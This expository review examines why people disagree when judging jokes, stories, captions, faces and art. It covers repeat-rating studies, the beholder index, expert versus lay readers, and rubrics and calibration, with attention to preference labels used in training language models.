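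| Comparison | Same card chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice and the player | 10% |
| Language models and the player | 13% to 18% |
| Most popular card and the player | 19.1% |
| Two different language models | 21% to 45% |
| The same model, with the cards reshuffled | 50% to 63% |

The popularity rule ignores the black card and picks whichever of the ten white cards won most often in about 84,000 other rounds. All five models did worse than this rule, although they were given the whole joke. A small machine-learning program that also used the text of the black card reached only 19.8%. Some punchlines seem to appeal to many people whatever the setup, but the program may also have been too simple to capture much of how setup and punchline work together.

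The data can't show whether the models judge humour worse than people do. Each round contains only one player's choice, so nobody knows how often two players would choose the same card. Suppose that in every round 19% of players would pick the most popular card and the rest would split evenly among the other nine. Two players would then agree only 11% of the time, so a model that matched 18% of choices would predict a player's choice better than another player would. If two players would actually agree in half the rounds, 18% would be a very poor result. The popularity rule shows that the models could have done at least slightly better, but it doesn't show how much improvement was possible.

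The models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the players, partly because of tendencies that have little to do with the joke. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for players. All five chose cards about politics or identity less often than players did. A simple formula that used only a card's position and topics predicted 17% to 36% of the models' choices. The tests ran in early 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

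Fettach and colleagues also checked whether the models matched some groups of players more often than the low average. They compared players by gender, sexual orientation, race, politics, country and US state, and found no clear differences. With 824 identifiable players, the test could have missed modest differences. It also measured only how often the models matched each group, and two groups with quite different tastes could match the models equally rarely.

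A larger sample reveals differences between groups, but they are small. In *Don't Take it Personally*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) analysed about 122,000 of the HaHackathon humour ratings. Men gave higher marks than women in 53.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Raters aged 26 to 40 were the most likely to give high marks. These results show how generous each group was, but a generous group could still rank the jokes in the same order as a strict one. Gender explains very little of the disagreement about any particular joke.

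### What millions of ratings can settle

The largest collection of humour ratings comes from the *New Yorker* magazine, which invites readers to write captions for a cartoon. Other readers then rate the captions online as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. Fettach and colleagues cite a 2024 project that assembled 250 million of these ratings. A single caption may have from a few dozen to a few thousand ratings, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models that includes the captions. The number varies partly because the rating system directs more votes to captions that seem to be doing well.

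A caption's average score is very precise when this many people vote on it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a sample of 18,750 captions with a median of 123 votes each. If readers disagreed about captions as much as HaHackathon's raters disagreed about jokes, the average of 123 votes would have a reliability of about 0.95, but two individual readers would still put a pair of captions in the same order only 54% of the time.

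Precise rankings also let researchers choose pairs of captions that are far apart in rank, and people agree about those pairs. For *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five experts, including well-known cartoonists and editors, judged two pairs of captions from each of 50 contests. One pair compared the top-ranked caption with the 1,000th, and the other compared the 30th with the 300th. The experts agreed strongly. This confirms that the crowd's ranking reflects something experts also recognise, but it doesn't show whether they would agree about the captions ranked first and second, which is closer to the choice a reward model faces late in training.

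Vote totals show how many readers found each caption funny, but however many votes there are, they don't show whether the same readers enjoyed two similar captions. They also don't show whether a reader would give the same answer a week later, which is needed to distinguish taste from noise.

Crowd ratings also can't establish whose judgement should count. The New Yorker's editors choose three finalists for each contest, and *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) treats the editors and the crowd as separate audiences when testing whether models can pick the better caption. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* has a rule against treating the crowd's ratings as the correct answer. It uses the editors' choices as its main label and keeps the crowd's verdict as a separate one.

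## Is the disagreement noise or taste?

A vote total doesn't show why some readers disagree with the majority. Someone who chose the less popular of two stories may have skimmed both and might choose differently tomorrow, or they may like that kind of story and choose it every time. If carelessness causes the disagreement, averaging over more raters brings the score closer to what every reader wants. If taste causes it, the average becomes more precise but still suits some readers badly.

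### Two views of a dissenting label

The older view is that every text has a quality that all raters are trying to judge, and that each label measures that quality with some error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of methods for handling disagreement, traces this approach to a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The procedure guesses the correct answer for each item from the raters' labels, then estimates each rater's error rate by comparing their labels with those guesses. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to raters with fewer apparent errors, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

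There is a good case that the disagreement is noise. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 project by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some paid raters also rush. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked people to choose between the two 150-word literary passages in each pair, and two of the first 15 recruits spent less than ten seconds per pair. Averaging cancels independent mistakes, and large panels do produce stable rankings of poems and captions.

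The opposing view, called perspectivism, treats differences between readers as information. Its supporters accept that raters make mistakes but reject the assumption that there is a single correct answer. A reader who dislikes sentimental endings will repeatedly disagree, for the same reason, with a majority that likes them. Dawid and Skene's procedure would give this reader a high error rate and discount their labels, even if they judged consistently. Hiring more raters would not remove the disagreement, because the larger panel would contain the same mixture of tastes.

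Kraus and Kroll argue that how disagreement should be treated depends on the task. They call it noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and signal when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Choosing the better story clearly requires raters to draw on these, but they can be careless about matters of taste too, so researchers still have to measure how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is signal.

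### Why agreement statistics can't decide

Suppose 73% of labels favour story A over story B, roughly the split that matched the 60% agreement on novel chapters. This could happen because every reader slightly prefers A but wavers, choosing it 73% of the time. It could also happen because 73% of readers always choose A and the other 27% always choose B. In both cases, two readers agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%. Kappa and alpha are also the same, because both cases produce the same labels.

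Asking the same readers to judge the pair again helps separate noise from taste. If they all waver, they repeat their earlier choice only 61% of the time, whereas readers with fixed tastes repeat it every time. Real readers presumably fall in between, so researchers need to compare how often people agree with themselves and with others.

### Asking the same people twice

In 2006 the psychologist Hönekopp used this comparison to study whether the beauty of a face depends on who is judging it. Raters mark every item twice, and the analyst splits the variance of the marks into parts. Shared taste is the variance that comes from some items being more popular than others. Private taste is the variance that comes from a rater marking particular items higher or lower, both times, than the items' popularity and the rater's general generosity would predict. Noise is the variance that comes from a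 rater marking the same item differently the second time.

Hönekopp's beholder index gives private taste as a share of private and shared taste together:

beholder index = private taste / (private taste + shared taste)

The index runs from 0, when raters share all their stable preferences, to 1, when they share none.

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues applied the method to abstract paintings and male faces. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students, rated 100 of each on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. Half rated them by their own taste, and the other half estimated what people in general would like. The table shows the first group's results.

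| Source of variance | What it represents | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Shared taste | 0.460 (15.9%) | 1.179 (44.7%) |
| Rater-by-stimulus | Private taste | 1.342 (46.5%) | 0.677 (25.7%) |
| Rater | General harshness or generosity | 0.380 (13.2%) | 0.260 (9.9%) |
| Session effects | Shifts between the two weeks | 0.051 (1.8%) | 0.040 (1.5%) |
| Error | Noise | 0.653 (22.6%) | 0.480 (18.2%) |

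For abstract art, the index is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460) = 0.74, so about three quarters of the women's stable taste was private. For faces, the index is 0.36.

A second version of the index counts harshness and generosity as private taste, which raises the figures to 0.79 and 0.44. The version that leaves them out suits preference labels better, because a rater's harshness or generosity doesn't affect which of two stories they choose.

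The correlations tell the same story more directly. For paintings, a woman's marks correlated at about 0.7 with her own marks a week later, but at only about 0.2 with another woman's. The variances explain both numbers. Two raters have only shared taste in common, so their correlation should be about 0.460 / (0.460 + 1.342 + 0.653) = 0.19. A rater's two sets of marks also have her private taste in common, which gives (0.460 + 1.342) / (0.460 + 1.342 + 0.653) = 0.73. Dividing one by the other removes the noise and leaves a convenient approximation:

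beholder index ≈ 1 − (correlation between raters / correlation of a rater with themselves)

If the women had all judged one common quality with equal error, the two correlations would have been the same. The average marks for the paintings still had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for a panel of this size.

### Faces, voices and photographs

The index depends on the items as well as the raters. Hönekopp estimated it at 0.49 for faces in one experiment, while Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, obtained 0.31 for the attractiveness of unfamiliar people. They suggest that age may explain the gap. The people in their photographs were about 20 to 70 years old, while those in Hönekopp's were 16 to 37, and their student raters would tend to agree that older faces were less attractive.

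Leder and colleagues chose paintings that varied in popularity because a uniform set could exaggerate the role of private taste. If their paintings had varied twice as much in shared appeal and nothing else had changed, the index would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.59. Similarly, adding broken stories to a test of fiction would lower the index, and comparing only polished ones would raise it.

Strong private taste can coexist with a lot of noise, as it does in ratings of voices. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024), 22 trained singers recorded the same melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias. They also spoke the lyrics as if to an adult and as if to a baby. Sixty-two listeners rated how much they liked each recording, then repeated the task within about two weeks. On average, a listener's two sets of ratings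 correlated at only 0.49, and individual listeners ranged from −0.13 to 0.78. Of the preferences that persisted, 59% to 75% were private, depending on the style.

*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019) attributes 19% of the variation in beauty ratings of photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes to shared taste, 58% to private taste and 23% to noise. These shares come from squared correlations, which make shared taste look smaller than Hönekopp's method does. The unsquared correlations, about 0.40 between people and 0.88 within one person, imply a beholder index of roughly 0.55.

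| Items and question | Time between ratings | Correlation with own marks | Correlation between raters | Beholder index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract art, liking (Leder and colleagues) | One week | 0.71 | About 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Male faces, attractiveness (Leder and colleagues) | One week | 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Unfamiliar faces, attractiveness (Kramer and colleagues) | Same session | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
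| Voices, liking (Bruder and colleagues) | Up to two weeks | 0.49 | – | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Photographs, beauty (Brielmann and Pelli) | Same session | About 0.88 | 0.40 | About 0.55 |

Raters probably look more consistent when they repeat the task in one session, because they can remember their earlier marks and their mood has had little time to change. Some of the disagreement attributed to taste in the same-session studies may therefore be temporary.

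It is hard to predict where stories would fall in this table. According to one theory, people agree about natural things, such as faces and landscapes, because these matter to everybody in similar ways, and disagree about human creations because each person brings their own associations. Bruder and colleagues tested a version of this theory. They predicted more agreement about lullabies than about opera, but found practically the same amount for both. They found the most agreement about speech addressed to babies, apparently because so many listeners disliked it.

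### From pictures to texts

The results on stories and jokes in the previous two sections compare different readers, not the same reader at different times. Even studies that have people read a text twice may collect only one rating. In *Affinity for Poetry and Aesthetic Appreciation of Joyful and Sad Poems*, 128 people read each poem twice but rated it only after the second reading. The researchers included the second reading to deepen appreciation.

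Repeat readings of narrative are rare, but *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports one. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the plot, then did it again months later. The divisions fell in much the same places, but the labels often differed. The changes were systematic, in that both readings followed largely the same sequence of roles but started it one step apart. A reader can therefore change an answer because their interpretation has shifted slightly, without having been careless. But this is one person's analysis of plot, and it doesn't show how stable a reader's enjoyment is.

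The evidence that readers have lasting private tastes in fiction is therefore mostly indirect. But we can calculate how inconsistent readers would have to be for noise alone to explain their disagreement. The HANNA story ratings have an average single-rater reliability of 0.18, and HaHackathon's funniness ratings have an alpha of 0.12. The table applies the approximation above to both, for several assumed levels of self-consistency. The second column uses the arcsine formula.

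| Correlation with own earlier marks | Reader orders two texts the same way again | Implied index, stories | Implied index, jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.49, as for voices | 66% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 0.71, as for abstract art | 75% | 0.75 | 0.83 |

If noise explained nearly all the disagreement about stories, readers would contradict their own earlier ordering almost as often as they would by chance. That seems unlikely, given how consistent people are when they judge voices and paintings. But the implied figures reflect more than taste, because HANNA's raters judged qualities such as coherence, and both reliability figures count differences in raters' harshness as disagreement, which raises the implied index.

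Raters may also be more or less consistent with texts than with pictures. A joke may lose its surprise on a second reading, which would lower a reader's marks and perhaps change how they rank the texts. But people may also remember a story's plot better than one painting in a long series, and so repeat their earlier rating.

Repeat viewings of film clips, which unfold over time as stories do, give a little more evidence that hasty first impressions don't cause most disagreement. If they did, people should agree more the second time. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* reports how well each viewer's ratings correlated with the average of the others at both viewings. For dance clips, the average correlation went from 0.43 to 0.31 in one group and from 0.40 to 0.42 in another. For landscapes, it went from 0.44 to 0.39 and from 0.50 to 0.54.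 The estimates are imprecise, but they show no general move towards agreement.

### When raters answer different questions

Raters can also disagree because the task is unclear. Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two general-purpose preference collections described earlier. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements into ten categories. The table omits the four about refusals to answer, which matter little for fiction. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

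| Cause | Share in MultiPref | Share in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

In one unclear request, a user asked a language model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer described the server's qualities in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Other disagreements come from aesthetic taste, such as those over two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Taste would probably account for a larger share of disagreements in a collection of only stories and poems.

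Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. Their categories show that raters usually had an understandable reason to disagree, which is evidence against treating every minority label as an error. But the researchers inferred those reasons from the texts and did not ask the same raters to judge the pairs again, so the taxonomy can't show how much of the disagreement would persist. It also has no category for raters who wavered or clicked carelessly, since the errors in the table are faults in the answers, such as false statements. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences also removed many of the cases where wavering is most likely.

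Repeat ratings alone don't solve the problem of unclear questions. Suppose one rater always takes "better" to mean better written, and another always takes it to mean more enjoyable. They will disagree consistently, and the beholder index will count this as private taste. If a rater switches between the two meanings, the ambiguity will count as noise instead. Changing the wording and measuring agreement again can expose the problem, as it did when a clearer interface raised agreement about which Spanish tweets were jokes.

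In a study by Leder and colleagues, some women rated faces and abstract art by their own taste, while others estimated other people's taste. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for abstract art, although the averages for abstract art were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.92. Noise also made up more of the variance when women estimated others' taste (31%) than when they followed their own (23%), which suggests that they were less sure what others would like. If stories resemble abstract art, asking "Which story do you prefer?" and "Which story would most people prefer?" could produce noticeably different rankings.

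### Predicting a reader's next choice

When no rater has rated the same text twice, a rater's other judgements can substitute for a second rating. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) does this with political arguments that leave part of their reasoning unstated. It separates votes that fit a rater's usual pattern from votes that are unusual for that rater, which are more likely to reflect inconsistency. An unusual vote can still be a sincere exception, so this is weaker evidence than asking the rater again.

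A more demanding test is whether a reader's past choices help predict their later ones. They should help if readers have lasting tastes of their own. If all readers have the same taste and differ only through noise, a reader's past choices add nothing useful to a precise average of everyone's ratings.

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, ran this test with ratings from Jester, a website where people rated jokes from −10 to +10. They took 14,000 people who had all rated the same 100 jokes and divided them into groups of 250. For each group they set aside 25 jokes, then took pairs of those jokes and predicted which one each person had rated higher. One method used the whole group's average rating of each joke. Another gave more weight to members whose ratings of other jokes resembled the person's own.

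Two people's ratings correlated at only 0.11 on average, and copying a random person correctly predicted which of two jokes someone preferred about 54% of the time. This level of agreement is almost the same as the estimate for HaHackathon's raters. The group average predicted a person's preferences better than the similarity method until that person had rated about 15 jokes, after which the similarity method did better. Methods that relied mainly on averaging worked best for more than four fifths of people when each person had rated five jokes, but for only 10% when each had rated 75.

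This result is good evidence that people have lasting differences in their sense of humour. Noise can't easily explain it, because a careless mark on one joke doesn't help to predict a preference between two others. It's also unlikely that the method simply gave more weight to careful raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 250 people already has a reliability of about 0.97, which leaves very little noise for better weighting to remove.

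It doesn't show how large those differences are. Each person rated each joke once, so the remaining prediction errors mix noise with tastes that nobody else in the group had. Only about a fifth of the site's users rated all 100 jokes, and they may have been unusually keen on jokes.

The same experiment supports a practical argument for pooling ratings. When little is known about a reader, the average can be the best available guess even if tastes differ. However, the group average predicted worse than chance for people with unusual tastes.

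This kind of evidence is less clear for literary writing. The 60 readers in the *LiteraryTaste* collection agreed little, with an average kappa of 0.14. Chung and colleagues predicted individual readers' choices with 75.8% accuracy and majority choices with 67.7%, but these are different targets. They also chose the stage of training that was most accurate on the test pairs. Each reader's test had only ten pairs, so this selection could raise the individual figure considerably.

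### Describing a text and liking it

People often agree about what something is like but disagree about whether they like it. Belfi's readers agreed about the emotional tone of poems but not their appeal, and Castro's visitors agreed more about whether a tweet was a joke than about how funny it was. Kramer and colleagues found a similar pattern with faces. Ten people rated each of six traits, and each person rated the same 200 photographs twice in one session. For unfamiliar faces, the beholder index was 0.18 for age and 0.21 for gender, compared with 0.31 for attractiveness and 0.41 for trustworthiness.

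A likely reason is that liking depends on how much a reader values each quality. Suppose two readers agree perfectly about how vivid and how sad each story is, and that vividness and sadness vary equally and independently. One reader values both qualities equally. The other values vividness just as much but dislikes sadness half as strongly. Their overall preferences can then be written as

first reader's liking = vividness + sadness

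second reader's liking = vividness − ½ × sadness

The correlation between the two is (1 × 1 − 1 × ½) / (√2 × √1.25), or about 0.32. By the arcsine formula, these readers would order a pair of stories the same way only 60% of the time, even though they agree on how vivid and how sad each story is and make no mistakes. Reading more carefully or defining vividness and sadness more clearly would not change that.

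Personal associations can add further disagreement. Leder and colleagues suggest that a Jackson Pollock painting might remind one viewer of an untidy desk and another of an untidy life. Stories have more definite content than abstract paintings, but readers still connect them with different memories.

The choice of items may explain part of the contrast between describing and liking. Kramer and colleagues point out that high agreement about masculinity is almost inevitable when a set contains both men's and women's faces. Likewise, jokes are easy to recognise in a collection that mixes them with news. Raters would probably agree less if they saw only borderline cases.

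Some questions that sound descriptive also have answers that depend on the rater. Kramer and colleagues asked their raters how much each face resembled their own mother or father, and the beholder index rose to 0.82. Each rater was comparing the faces with different parents, so adding raters could not reveal which face looks most like "the" parent. Belfi's readers showed that a poem's vividness also depends partly on the reader.

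## Who disagrees with whom, and do expertise and training remove the disagreement?

Readers with lasting tastes of their own may still fall into a few groups. Gender and age explain little of the disagreement about jokes. Literary training may explain more, because critics and writers have read widely and practised explaining what makes a text good. If experts agree with one another, developers could remove much of the disagreement by hiring them or training other people to judge as they do.

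### Two groups of readers

In some comparisons of human and machine writing, readers prefer the machine's stories, and in others they hardly ever do. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that differences between readers explain much of this contradiction. They combined five public collections, with 1,471 stories and marks from 101 raters.

The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, spread of themes and changes in emotional tone. They added up each rater's marks for a story to get one score, then paired stories that the rater had scored differently. For each rater, they trained a separate program to predict the preferred story in each pair from the differences in features. Each program produced 17 weights, which indicate how much each feature helped its predictions. They then sorted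 the 101 sets of weights into two groups by similarity, without using any information about the raters' backgrounds.

The groups matched the raters' expertise quite well. One was mostly lay readers, whose choices depended more on readability, sentence complexity and varied vocabulary. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices depended more on the spread of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone. Creative writing students were split between the two. Preference for AI-written text also fell with expertise, from 58% among business students to 2% among the experts who judged a collection called TTCW.

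| Collection | Raters | Human texts | AI texts | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | 68 business students | Film synopses from public databases | Synopses by BART-large, a small model | 58% |
| HANNA | 10 online workers | Stories by average writers | Stories by 10 systems, the best of which was GPT-2 | – |
| Confederacy | 10 creative writing students | 5 stories | 60 stories by 12 models | 23% |
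| Pron vs Prompt | 6 critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | Synopses by GPT-4 | 13% |
| TTCW | 7 critics and writers | 12 *New Yorker* stories | 36 stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

The comparison in the table also has a serious weakness, because each collection had only one kind of rater. Any difference between raters could instead be a difference between collections. The business students compared a small model's 80-word synopses with ordinary human ones, while the TTCW experts compared stories by early chatbots with stories published in the *New Yorker*. Given the experts' stories, the business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* ones.

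Two of the collections suggest that raters' preferences depend a great deal on the texts they are given. HANNA's raters were not literary experts, but they gave the human stories higher marks than the machine stories on every criterion. In Confederacy, the students marked GPT-4's stories above the human ones on most criteria. They chose AI text only 23% of the time overall, but that figure is low because it includes much weaker models.

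The weights are also hard to compare, because the two groups judged different things. The business students marked each synopsis for readability, understandability, creativity, relevance and attractiveness, so two of the five marks in their total concerned ease of reading. The TTCW experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about craft and originality. Programs trained on these totals could easily give readability more weight for the students than for the experts, even if both groups had the same taste.

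A feature can also look important because it happens to separate the human texts from the machine texts. GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful than Pron's (average sentiment scores of 0.78 and 0.05), so a critic who preferred Pron's for some other reason would still appear to care about emotional tone. The business students' synopses contained only about one type of rhetorical device each, compared with about ten in the TTCW stories, so the students had little variety to respond to.

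The result for vocabulary is also doubtful. The measure divides a text's word count by another count, so it can't be negative, but the published averages for the business students' synopses are −646 for human texts and −239 for machine texts. The measure probably failed on such short texts.

### When both groups judge the same texts

A fairer test gives experts and lay readers the same pairs. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, using excerpts of up to 450 words that imitated 50 acclaimed authors. The experts were 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes, who also wrote the human excerpts but never judged their own. The lay readers were 516 people with college degrees. Each pair had one human and one AI excerpt, and raters had to choose one without knowing who or what had written either.

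The researchers produced the AI excerpts either by prompting GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro with samples of an author's work, or by fine-tuning GPT-4o on all of that author's books. Three experts and about 20 lay readers judged each pair. The table gives the published kappas and estimates of how often two raters from the same group chose the same excerpt. The estimates come from solving the kappa formula for agreement, using each group's overall preference for AI text.

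| Question and type of AI text | Experts choosing AI | Experts' kappa | Two experts agree | Lay readers choosing AI | Lay readers' kappa | Two lay readers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted | 27% | 0.41 | 77% | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
| Better written, fine-tuned | 58% | 0.67 | 84% | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted | 29% | 0.58 | 83% | 51% | 0.10 | 55% |
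| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned | 74% | 0.54 | 82% | 80% | 0.26 | 76% |

The experts agreed with one another about which excerpt was better written far more than the lay readers did, and for the prompted texts the two groups tended to have opposite preferences. The texts can't explain the difference here, so Marco and colleagues seem to be right that experts and lay readers judge differently, even though their own data couldn't establish it.

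Adding lay raters would not reproduce the experts' verdict. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of 19 lay readers judging prompted texts a reliability of about 0.62, close to the 0.68 for three experts. But the experts mostly chose the human excerpt, while the lay readers leaned towards the AI one.

Experts and lay readers also gave different reasons for their judgments. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the explanations of the same 28 experts with those of 131 lay readers. Lay readers tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for writing long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, imagery and sentence structure, and often picked out the same details. For example, two independently criticised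 an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. This split roughly matches the two groups that Marco and colleagues describe.

Poetry provides more evidence that expertise changes what readers value. Chaudhuri, Dooley and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Poetic Creativity*, had 39 people with degrees in English literature and 57 without rate the same 36 poems. Across both groups, aesthetic appeal best predicted a poem's creativity rating, followed by how surprising the poem was and how positive it made the reader feel. The strength of all three links differed between the two groups.

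The experts' agreement about fiction still has several possible causes. They received $75 for ten judgements of quality, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour, so the experts may have taken more care. They had also studied in similar programmes, and they may have recognised faults typical of AI. Recognising these faults cannot fully explain their agreement about quality, because it rose after fine-tuning, when a leading AI detector flagged 3% of the machine texts, down from 97%.

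Carelessness doesn't fully explain the lay readers' results either, since people who clicked at random would not have favoured AI text. But without repeated judgements, we can't tell how much of either group's disagreement was noise.

### The case for a common standard

The philosopher David Hume argued that good judges of art need practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. On this view, people disagree because most of them are poor judges, and better judges would reveal a standard that already exists.

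The psychologist Teresa Amabile applied a similar idea in the consensual assessment technique, the method behind the expert panels described earlier. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* summarises its rules. The task must be open-ended, allow novel responses and result in something that people can judge. Raters must have experience in the field and work independently. They must see the works in random order and compare them with one another, not with an outside standard. They must also rate qualities other than creativity, such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal.

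These rules make agreement informative, because the raters can't persuade one another and have no rubric to follow. If they still rank the works similarly, they must have had something in common before they started. Researchers have used the technique for children's drawings, students' short stories and improvised jazz, and *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* still calls it a "gold standard".

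But the technique can't show why experts agree. They might see a quality that beginners miss, or they might have learned the same preferences from the same teachers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how the slogan of American creative writing programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Two experts trained in the same period might agree more than two trained decades apart, even though both pairs would meet Amabile's requirements.

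Experience doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five haiku experts used Amabile's procedure to rate undergraduates' poems. The reliability of their average rating was below 0.20, which implies less than 0.05 for a single rater. Two of the experts would have ranked a pair of poems the same way no more than about 52% of the time, although differences in harshness may have lowered this figure. The researchers left the ratings out of their analysis. If other teams also drop panels that disagree, published results will make the procedure look more dependable than it is.

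*Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020) tested the prediction that more knowledgeable viewers agree more. Fifty art history students and 50 psychology students rated three abstract artworks, and lines and colours taken from them, on 14 scales. Everyone repeated the ratings at least two days later so that the researchers could calculate the beholder index, the proportion of stable taste that is particular to the individual. The table shows some of the results for whole artworks.

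| Scale | Art history students | Psychology students |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Happy or sad | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Heavy or light | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Like or dislike | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Interesting or uninteresting | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Art history students didn't consistently agree with each other more than psychology students did. Even among the art historians, about four fifths of stable preference was particular to the individual. The small differences between columns mean little, because there were only three artworks and no significance tests. Abstract art may also differ from fiction, where people in writing workshops practise criticising the same texts together.

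Expertise may reduce disagreement more for jokes than for stories. Spangher and colleagues cite a project in which seven joke writers rated the funniness of 80 texts with an alpha of 0.40, compared with 0.12 for HaHackathon's raters. But the two groups rated different texts, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one across the five collections of stories.

### What rubrics and calibration achieve

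A rubric tells raters which qualities to judge and what each mark means, but it doesn't ensure that experts will agree. TTCW's experts all answered the same questions, and their kappa still ranged from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for theme. Agreement should have been easy, because the human stories passed 85% of the tests while those by GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 passed 30% or less.

Rubrics work better for qualities people can check. Spangher and colleagues list a project in which experts classified unreliable narrators with a kappa above 0.7. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar pattern in visual design, where experts agreed more about whether a design followed the request than about its visual appeal.

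A rubric can also settle questions of taste in advance. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a scale from 0 to 3 for expert raters of creative writing. A 3 is for original, professional work that might appear in a literary magazine, and a 2 is for competent writing with a predictable story. A rater who loves a well-made but predictable romance has to give it a 2. Two raters with opposite feelings about predictable plots could therefore give the same score.

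Calibration goes further by having raters practise together and discuss difficult cases. In *Are children really more creative than adults?*, five raters learned the scales, practised under supervision and discussed their doubts, then independently rated drawings and lists of unusual uses for objects. Cronbach's alpha for their averages was between 0.79 and 0.98, which corresponds to a single-rater reliability of 0.43 to 0.91. These figures are high, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the training contributed.

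In *Puffed Up Creativity?*, three raters trained by scoring a fifth of the data together with one of the researchers. They then counted the unusual uses that people had suggested for a brick and a box. Building a wall with a brick was a usual use, and exercising with one was unusual. Cronbach's alpha was 0.97 for the brick and 0.99 for the box. The raters had agreed on how to classify the answers, which didn't require them to find the same answers clever.

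Filtering can also raise agreement, as it did for HelpSteer3-Preference. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 350 creative writing samples, then removed those on which the raters disagreed, leaving 207. If the disagreements were about which text was better, two raters had originally agreed on about 73% of samples on average.

### Criteria that experts don't state

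Rubrics and training would be more effective if experts could explain exactly how they judge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine experts in language technology and IT, who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The experts later answered a questionnaire about their backgrounds and their criteria for each score, and explained their reasoning on several examples.

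The researchers then adapted a language model to imitate each expert, giving it either the expert's background alone or the background and the stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered the model's accuracy for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one, although it should have helped if the experts had described their judgement accurately. Adding the worked examples as well didn't solve the problem.

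This is consistent with experts relying on different criteria that they can't fully state, but it isn't strong evidence of that. The model had only 8 billion parameters and predicted the exact score less than 40% of the time, so it may have failed to use good explanations. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so their views may have changed by then, or they may have been justifying their scores.

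The experts also disagreed with their own earlier scores. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. The rest had moved by one point, more often up than down. The paper doesn't report the number of scores, which could be as low as eight given the percentages. Business proposals also differ from fiction, since some of the disagreement was about market predictions.

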